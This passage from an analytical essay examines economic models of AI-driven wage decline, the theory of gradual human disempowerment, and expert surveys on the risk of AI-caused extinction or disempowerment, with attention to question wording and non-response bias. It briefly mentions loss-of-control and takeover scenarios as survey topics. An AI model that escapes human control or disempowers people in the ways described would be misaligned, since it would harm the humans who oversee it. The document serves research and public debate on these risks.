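The worker can get by until the price of a machine-hour falls below about $68. At $10 per machine-hour, she still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and an employer could gain by hiring her. An hour of her work still buys two meals, because the price of meals has fallen along with her wage. But she can't afford housing, because machines have not made land any cheaper.

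Her job may also disappear before her wage reaches $1. If it costs $3 an hour to supervise and insure her, nobody will hire her to save a dollar's worth of machine time. A minimum wage would have the same effect. The example leaves out these costs, but most employers have to pay them.

Restrepo reaches a similar result for a whole economy. In the long run, the wage of a person with skill s who does work that machines also do is

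W(s) = A × CEU(s)

Here CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replace the person in the most computationally demanding work the skill allows, and A is the real price of a unit of computing power. For the cook, CEU is a tenth of a machine-hour and A is the machine's rent. People who do work that has not been automated earn less than this formula gives, because employers would switch to the machine if people cost more.

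Restrepo explains why people can't do better than this for long by specializing in bottleneck work and leaving the rest to machines. If machines produced more and more of everything else while a fixed number of people did all the cooking, meals would become so scarce that it would be profitable to have machines cook too. Once they do, the machine's cost sets the price of a meal, and the cook's wage stops growing with the economy. Ricardo's principle doesn't prevent this, because the larger trading partner can produce both goods.

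How wages fall depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, machines take over each skill's tasks gradually, starting with the least demanding, and people have time to move to other tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly when somebody works it out. Until then, people whose work can't be automated may earn a large premium. A surgeon's pay could therefore rise for years while AI improves, and she could infer very little from that about her future pay.

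Restrepo also finds, surprisingly, that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If a small group of workers left the AGI economy and produced things the way people do now, they would produce as much as they do today. If the AGI economy were paying workers less than that on average, total output would rise when the group left. But this can't happen in his model, because the economy already arranges work so that output is as high as possible.

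The proof concerns the sum of all wages, so some people can still lose badly. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things, but a group that leaves the AGI economy to live as before would have to outbid it for farmland and energy. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails in that case but thinks the harm would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and partly because people own the land and would collect the higher rents. People as a group do own the land, but the higher rents wouldn't help the cook, who is a tenant.

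Kulveit and colleagues are much more worried about the same resources. They describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't meet basic needs, even though the economy looks rich. They and Restrepo disagree mostly about how far the supply of these resources can grow and who will own them. Neither paper settles that disagreement, but Restrepo's result shows that cheap machines alone aren't enough to make everybody poor.

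Labor's share of income could still shrink towards zero. Restrepo shows that it can't exceed people's share of all computing power, human and machine. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, 10²¹ for all the world's computers today and up to 10⁵⁴ for the distant future. With eight billion people, the computers' total power would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times before this limit fell to one half. At the growth rate his figures imply since 2007, that would take about three or four decades. But replacing a person's work may take far less computing power than a brain uses, in which case the limit could fall to one half much sooner.

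Restrepo writes that AGI doesn't make human skills obsolete, because employers would still pay for them. He also writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". If obsolescence means that the world no longer needs human contributions, the people in his model are obsolete even though they still have jobs.

### From economic weight to political weight

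Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well today because neither can function without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so companies have to produce things that ordinary people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order, and has to worry about an uprising. If machines do all this work, people can still vote and complain, but governments and companies will have much less reason to respond.

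This process, called gradual disempowerment, can happen without any AI planning it or breaking a rule. Each company and ministry adopts AI because it works better, and people's influence declines as a side effect. In the milder form, called relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say.

The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, countries whose governments live on oil or similar income and need little from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments become more independent of their people because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing anyone. They contrast this with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed an educated workforce and the countries later became democracies.

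Not every oil-rich country fits this argument. Norway has a great deal of oil income, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government has sources of money besides its citizens' taxes. But most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when hardly anybody does.

Voters could use the state to protect themselves, for example by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state just as the state came to depend less on them. A government that no longer lived on its citizens' taxes would have less reason to keep them productive and cooperative, and paying them from AI profits would give it leverage over them. I think this loss of protection is a real danger, but they don't show that governments would usually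 take advantage of it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this scenario hardly fight back. Each loss of influence only makes the next more likely, while in real societies a threat also provokes strikes, new political movements and laws. He expects serious conflict to begin before the technology is finished, because people will see it coming. This makes a gradual loss of power less likely, but people can still lose such conflicts. Timing probably matters a great deal, because people will have much less power to resist once machines have replaced both workers and police. Strikes would no longer hurt employers, and protests would be easier to suppress.

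### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues collected forecasts that provide a partial check on this argument. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour. Only about 3% of invited experts completed it, so those who did may be unusual.

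Participants considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving taxis anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
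| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people; years of research in months or days; helping in any home or factory | 14.0% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. As in the AI Impacts survey, the scenarios described what AI could do without specifying how widely it would be adopted. But participants had to forecast what would happen in the real economy, so their answers include their views on adoption.

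One of these forecasts was of the US labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. These are the median forecasts for 2050:

| Group | All things considered | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% |

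Even twenty years after machines surpass people at most tasks, most of these experts expect most adults to be in the labor force. Part of the decline in participation would happen anyway as the population ages. Economists expect a participation rate of 59.2% in the slow scenario, so Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining decline of about four percentage points, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

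The labor force includes people who are looking for work and can't find it. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 6% unemployment in 2050 and the median AI expert 8%. Combined with the participation figures, these rates imply that about 52% of adults would be in work by the economists' forecasts and just under 50% by the AI experts'. Both shares are approximate because the medians come from separate questions, but they are well below today's level of around 60%.

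The economists are also very uncertain. Karger and colleagues combined their individual forecasts for the rapid scenario into one distribution, which gives a 10% chance that labor force participation will be below 44.8% in 2050 and a 10% chance that it will be above 64.7%. A rate of 44.8% would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce, while 64.7% would be higher than today's rate.

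These results count against mass economic obsolescence in the United States by 2050, at least as a central forecast. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect median household income to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000, after adjusting for inflation. They also expect workers' share of economic output to fall from 55% to 45%, and AI experts expect it to fall to 40%. Restrepo's model predicts a decline too, but both forecasts leave the share far above zero.

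The forecasts don't test the whole argument, because they cover "most" tasks rather than all of them. A few kinds of work that machines can't do could keep many people employed. The historical comparisons behind the forecasts may also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do the complex ones too. If so, the slow spread of electricity is a reason to expect delay but a poor guide to the eventual outcome.

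Labor force participation is also an imperfect measure of whether people are needed in the economy, because it includes people who work for $1 an hour and falls when people retire early on a generous public income. The economists in the study expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation in 2030 by two percentage points, without any change in what machines can do.

### How worried AI researchers are

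The AI Impacts survey came closer to asking about economic and political obsolescence in a set of questions about concern. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They could choose no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern. Three of the scenarios were close to obsolescence:

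- near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless;
- near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives;
- powerful AI systems with the wrong goals leave people with a smaller part in decisions.

These three came last when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how many respondents chose extreme concern. Even so, more than 30% of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 86% for the spread of false information, which ranked first, and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

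The 30% measures concern, not probability, and the low ranking doesn't mean that researchers think obsolescence is unlikely. A person can be concerned about something because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues note that the answers don't distinguish between these reasons. One researcher might give economic powerlessness a 3% chance and choose "substantial" because it would be a disaster. Another might give it a 60% chance and choose the same answer because she expects governments to provide for people. A third might think it nearly certain and choose "no concern" because she looks forward to a world without work.

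The question also covers only the thirty years to 2053, and the same survey's combined forecast put the chance of full automation of labor by 2051 at only about 20%. A researcher who expects automation to leave everyone powerless in 2100 could truthfully answer that this deserves little concern over the next thirty years.

The item about decisions is also limited to AI systems with the wrong goals. In gradual disempowerment, people can lose their influence even if every system does exactly what its owner asked. A respondent who was very worried about that would not have found it among the eleven items.

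## Estimates of extinction or permanent disempowerment

AI Impacts also asks researchers for probabilities, which are the figures people quote most often. According to Portfolio, the median researcher in the December 2024 wave gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean was 18.3%.

### How AI Impacts words the questions

Since 2022 the survey has included a question that names extinction outright. It begins "What probability do you put on", goes on to name a cause, and ends "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent sees one version, chosen at random:

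| Version | Cause named in the question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None |
| 100 years (new in 2023) | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" |

An older question, in use since 2016, covers the overall long-run impact of HLMI on humanity. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% probability among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

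Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, says she wrote the first two extinction questions because the older question seemed ambiguous. Respondents could have used "extremely bad" for a disaster that humanity would survive and recover from. The answers to the new questions were at least as high as the answers to the old one, which she took as a sign that respondents hadn't just been using strong language for ordinary disasters.

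### Results from 2022 to 2024

| Question | Year | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 5% | – | 149 |
| General | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| General | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Control | 2022 | 10% | – | 162 |
| Control | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| All three versions together | 2024 | – | 18.2% | 1,489 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 559 |
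| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

The 2022 and 2023 rows come from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts, who show the 2022 means for the extinction questions only in a chart. The 2024 rows come from Portfolio, which gives separate results only for the general version.

The median for the general version doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion changed much less. In 2023, 47% of those who answered it put the chance at 10% or more. If another three or four in every hundred had done the same, the median would already have been 10%.

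Pooling the three versions gives a better comparison. In 2023, about 47% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and the mean was 16.6%. In 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, 26% gave at least a 25% chance, and the mean was 18.2%. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but saying they thought the risk had doubled would be misleading.

The researchers also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers to the general version of the question ranged from 0% to 70%.

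Kauk then put the same question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median was also 10%, but the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models should not be counted as a second panel of independent experts, because they have probably learned from the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls, forecasters or the like. Estimates rose with price, from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. Kauk notes that price is only a rough guide to capability, so this may not mean that more capable models give higher estimates.

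### A higher answer to a narrower question

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity. Terrorists might use a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen, for example. Answers to the control version of the question should therefore be no higher than answers to the general version. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general version.

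For one person, this would be incoherent. The general probability is a sum of two parts:

P(catastrophe from AI) = P(catastrophe from loss of control) + P(catastrophe from AI in any other way)

Someone who put the total chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, and the chance of it happening through loss of control at 10%, would have to give all the other ways it could happen a combined probability of –5%.

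No researcher is known to have given the control version a higher probability than the general one, because each saw only one version. But if all researchers were consistent, the median for the whole field would be no higher for the control version than for the general one. The control version's higher median must therefore have come either from chance, if the researchers who got that version happened to be more worried, or from the wording.

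In 2022, Grace called the result weird and suspected it was due to chance. She pointed out that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, where a few respondents could move it to either figure. With about 150 answers to each version, that was a reasonable guess.

The same thing happened in 2023, though, with at least four times as many answers to each version. In that survey, 51% of respondents to the control version and 47% of respondents to the general one gave at least 10%, a difference that could still be due to chance. The difference between the means, 19.4% and 16.2%, is harder to attribute to chance. Kauk gives a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the general version. If the answers to the control version were about as spread out, chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one survey in 200.

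The wording probably had some effect. People often judge a specific story more likely than a vague description that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Machines escaping human control is a familiar story, whereas "future AI advances" brings nothing specific to mind. Some respondents may also have misread the control version as a question about how likely humans are to lose control, or how likely extinction would be if they did.

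The reversal doesn't show which version is closer to what researchers believe. Comparing the two medians also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from loss of control, because the share would come out at more than 100%.

AI Impacts reasons similarly about subsets in its FAQ. It argues that if a random group of researchers puts the risk within 100 years at 5%, the whole field must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. This is right as long as people are consistent. But the same argument applied to the control version would imply that the field puts the general risk at 10% or more, whereas the median answer to the general version in 2023 was 5%. The claim of "at least 5%" is safer because the median for every version was at least that high.

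The mean answer to the 100-year version was 14.4%, which was lower, as expected, than the 16.2% for the version without a time limit. The difference is small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, the two means suggest that researchers who fear such an outcome mostly fear it within the next century.

### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

The older question gives a fuller picture, because it makes researchers weigh their hopes against their fears. These are the 2023 results from AI Impacts:

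| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so the means do too, but the medians add up to only 75%. Combining outcomes therefore requires using the means. On average, researchers gave a 52% chance to a good outcome of either kind and a 27% chance to a bad one.

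Grace and colleagues found that many respondents were both hopeful and worried. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The 9% average for an extremely bad outcome is surprisingly low next to the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. Anyone who thinks extinction is extremely bad should give an extremely bad outcome at least as high a probability as extinction. Random assignment can't explain this gap, because almost everyone who took the survey answered both kinds of question.

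Some of the gap between the answers may be logically consistent, because the older question covers only the effects of HLMI. The general extinction question also covers less capable AI, such as a system that can help design a pathogen but can't wire a house. However, respondents to the older question must assume that HLMI will exist, so those who doubt that it ever will should, if anything, give a lower answer to the general question.

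The question format probably matters too, because people who answer a single question can write 20% for disaster without thinking about the other 80%. If they have to divide 100% among five outcomes, they must take every point they give to disaster from another outcome.

Answers to the two kinds of question also changed differently over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers therefore came to expect HLMI sooner but, at least by this measure, did not become more afraid of it. They do seem to have become less hopeful since 2016, when the median for an extremely good outcome was 20%. It was 10% in both later surveys, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed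 at 5%.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment to cover scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. It thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, because some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction.

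Researchers can give the same answer because they fear that everyone will die, that people will live comfortably but without control over the future, or that a worldwide dictatorship will use AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. The dictatorship leads to the same answer only if the researcher decides that it counts as disempowerment even though the dictators are human. Of the three fears, only that of a comfortable life without control is about political obsolescence.

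The word "similarly" adds a further difficulty, because respondents have to decide which kinds of disempowerment would be as severe as extinction. Two researchers might both give a 40% chance to the comfortable life without control and no chance to anything worse. If one thinks that life would be a mild loss and the other thinks it would be as bad as everybody dying, the first will answer 0% and the second 40%. Their answers differ only because of their values, since they agree about what will happen.

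A benign obsolescence would not count as extinction or disempowerment. In the rich country described earlier, machines do the work, but the citizens are alive and still govern themselves. On the older question, a respondent who expects such a future would put it under "on balance good" or even "extremely good", since the example given for the latter is rapid growth in human flourishing. A researcher who is sure that nobody will need to work by 2080, and who welcomes this, could answer 0% to the extinction question and give all her points to the good outcomes on the older question.

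The average of 52% for good outcomes may include many in which people become obsolete, so the extinction figures don't set an upper limit on the chance of obsolescence. They don't set a lower limit either, because AI could help kill everyone while the world still needs human workers.

### Earlier polls and the 2022 tournament

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of experts about good and bad outcomes in 2012 and 2013, before AI Impacts did, and published the results in 2016 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents gave about a one in three chance that the development of highly capable machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. AI Impacts' respondents gave a similar figure, 27%, for the same two outcomes in 2023. The two polls reached quite different people, so the small drop is weak evidence that experts have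 become more hopeful.

Grace and colleagues list other surveys with lower or less direct results. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, which included a very similar question about outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A person can call something plausible and still think it very unlikely, so the 36% can't be compared with a probability.

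The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, separated extinction from everything else. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause humanity to go extinct by 2100, and tried to persuade one another. The participants included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. Grace and colleagues give these results:

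| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The median AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. But the experts' median is very uncertain because there were so few of them, and the lower end of its interval is within the superforecasters' range.

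The AI experts' 3% is below the 5% that AI Impacts' respondents gave to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, as expected, because the tournament left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100. But the difference could just as well come from who took part, and an interval that reaches 10% is too wide to support subtracting 3% from 5% to get a 2% chance of disempowerment.

### LEAP's ninth wave

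LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about events that somebody could in principle count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a global catastrophe is one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. With about eight billion people in the world, that is more than 800 million deaths. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe of that size:

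| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to technical obsolescence. So even if machines become that capable by 2030, the median expert sees a 90% chance of reaching 2100 without AI causing deaths on this scale. Many people might be obsolete even if no such catastrophe occurs.

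LEAP's 10% is for a different event from the 10% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. LEAP's definition includes a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which AI Impacts' does not if the survivors recover and remain in control. A future in which people live safely under machines they can never overrule might count for AI Impacts but not for LEAP. Individuals use the same number for other events. In September 2026, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams said publicly that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That claim is far more alarming than either survey result because it is about everyone dying, and within only ten years.

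LEAP's 10% is also conditional on rapid progress. The economists' probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, given in the previous section, allow a rough overall estimate. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 3% and 7%. Because this estimate uses one group's probabilities to weight another's medians, it shows only that the unconditional figure is probably well below 10%.

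In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe this large from any cause, which the median expert puts at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each expert's two answers and found that the median expert attributes 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. These shares depend partly on what people count as AI-related. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, a nuclear war might count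 as AI-related just because the armies used AI, even if the war would have happened anyway.

Experts and superforecasters were much closer on a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. For the experts, that implies roughly a 31% chance by that year. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

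The superforecasters gave the higher estimate here, although in 2022 they gave a much lower one for extinction. They evidently think AI could do harm. Their disagreement with the experts in the tournament was about whether that harm could extend to killing everyone.

None of these LEAP questions is about people losing power, but another in the same wave comes closer. Experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will classify as authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia already are. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have joined them. The citizens of those countries would lose much of their say in government to other people, but their rulers might still need their labor.

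## How the answers depend on who is asked and how

The 10% median for extinction or severe disempowerment comes from a small share of the people AI Impacts tried to reach. For the December 2024 wave, it emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, or about 10%. Nearly a quarter of them had been invited by mistake, so the analysts dropped them. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the answers of those who remained.

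Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in this sample, because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. It is unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the figures. The nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that too many of them come from safety teams.

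Some evidence also points the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Those who worked in firms were more likely than the rest to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, though most of these firms are presumably not frontier laboratories.

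### How far non-response could move the median

A low response rate biases a survey's result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. This is called non-response bias, and a larger sample doesn't fix it.

In an invented example, a survey team invites 20,000 researchers, each of whom would answer 1%, 5% or 10% if they replied. The ones who would answer 10% find the topic more pressing, so they are twice as likely to reply:

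| Answer they would give | Researchers invited | Share who reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 7.5% | 600 |
| 5% | 5,200 | 7.5% | 390 |
| 10% | 6,800 | 15% | 1,020 |
| All | 20,000 | about 10% | 2,010 |

The median estimate among all 20,000 invited researchers is 5%, but the median among those who replied is 10%. The team would publish a figure twice the true one, although only about a third of the researchers it invited believe the risk is that large. If 2,400 of the researchers in the 5% row had been in the 1% row instead, the true median would be 1%, but the published one would still be 10%.

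The bias could also go in the other direction, if worried researchers were busier or more tired of surveys. When 90% of people don't respond, the responses alone can't show how far the median is off in either direction, because the nonrespondents could all have answered 0% or all have answered 50%. Confidence in the median therefore requires evidence about who doesn't respond.

### What AI Impacts checked

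On October 31, 2025, AI Impacts published Katja Grace's replies to the main criticisms of its survey. The replies mostly concern the 2023 wave. AI Impacts sent that survey to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses. Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%.

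AI Impacts tries to keep opinions about risk from influencing who replies. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts offered respondents $50 and sent many reminders to those who didn't answer. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no systematic difference to the response rate, although she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

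People who opened the survey saw three pages before they had to answer a question, and about 15% left at that stage. Only the third page mentioned extinction, and Grace thinks many had left before reaching it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. AI Impacts calculated that the 2023 median would still have been 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried.

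The analysts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. They gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would make the published figures too low.

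Committed campaigners can't have produced the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", and the median among those who said "a little" or "very little" was also 5%.

This check might not rule out a weaker kind of bias. Researchers who have hardly thought about the matter might be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about AI's future if they feel vaguely uneasy about it. Grace accepts that some bias may remain. She suggests a good test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents answer differently.

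The 2024 median is more sensitive to who responded than the 2023 one, because barely half of the answers were 10% or higher. Three more answers below 10% for every hundred respondents would have brought the median below 10%. The response rate also fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which is another reason to be cautious about the doubling of the median.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objects to questions that require respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, because he thinks almost any answer could support an alarming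 conclusion.

One fair criticism of the older AI Impacts question about the five outcomes of HLMI is that it has respondents assume HLMI will exist, which can make them seem more worried than they are. A researcher who gives HLMI a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, would answer 10%, even though she believes the overall chance of that outcome is 2%. The criticism applies less to the questions about extinction itself, which don't require that assumption and still drew higher answers on average.

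Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objects that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. A more specific question might produce answers that are easier to interpret, but they wouldn't necessarily be lower, since the version that names loss of control drew higher estimates than the general one.

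Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, is more concerned with the people missing from the survey. AI Impacts doesn't recruit from the main conferences on AI and ethics. She ignored her own invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspects that the people who do reply are more junior.

Mitchell's reason for not replying probably does little to bias the results, since busy people may hold any opinion. Dietterich's is a more serious problem, because the view that led him to refuse would probably also have affected his answers. Nobody knows how many researchers refuse for similar reasons. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to take part, and only twelve used it. Two of them mentioned harm they expected from such research, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down.

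O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object more generally that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. The charge about diversity is too strong, because anyone can see the wide spread of answers in the data, though not in the median. The charge about uncertainty is harder to answer, because two people can both write 10% when one has thought about the question for years and the other for ten seconds.

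Grace had answered some of the same complaints before O'Donovan and colleagues' March 2026 paper came out, in replies to an earlier account of the same survey. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered them. Half of the respondents also considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Grace grants that the forecasts are rough, but even a survey of poor forecasters can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

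Some critics suspect the survey's funders of influencing it. AI Impacts has received money from organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that such funding has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She also thinks it would be strange to pay respondents $100,000 to reduce bias and then add bias on purpose. This is a good reply to an accusation of dishonesty, but it doesn't show that people with other interests would have chosen the same questions.

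### An open question about worries

The UCL team instead collected the names of people who had posted papers on AI to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024 it e-mailed 99,516 of them, without offering payment, and asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They could answer in their own words.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for this survey, while Grace reports 4%. Both are correct, but they count different groups. Of the people invited, 7.6% (7,595) started the survey and 4% (4,260) are in the final dataset. AI Impacts' 15% response rate for 2023 counts everyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison.

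The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. These are the four most common worries, followed by three that bear on extinction or loss of control:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

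More than twice as many answers were about jobs as about existential risk, so more researchers seem to be thinking about economic obsolescence than about extinction. Hardly anyone wrote about people losing their agency.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says she sorted most of these answers herself. She sees them as a corrective to the headlines about extinction, but adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The line between these two concerns is a matter of judgement. The last three rows add up to 8.4%, but their combined share could be lower because some answers may appear in more than one category.

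### How 3% and 10% can both be true

Suppose a hundred researchers all think AI-generated misinformation is almost certain to do serious damage in the next few years, and all give a 10% chance to human extinction or severe disempowerment. If asked for their greatest worry, all hundred might well write "misinformation". The UCL team would then correctly report that 0% of them put existential risk first, and AI Impacts would correctly report a median of 10%.

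Conversely, as with the concern ratings, a researcher might rank extinction first because nothing else would be as terrible, even if they give it only a 1% chance.

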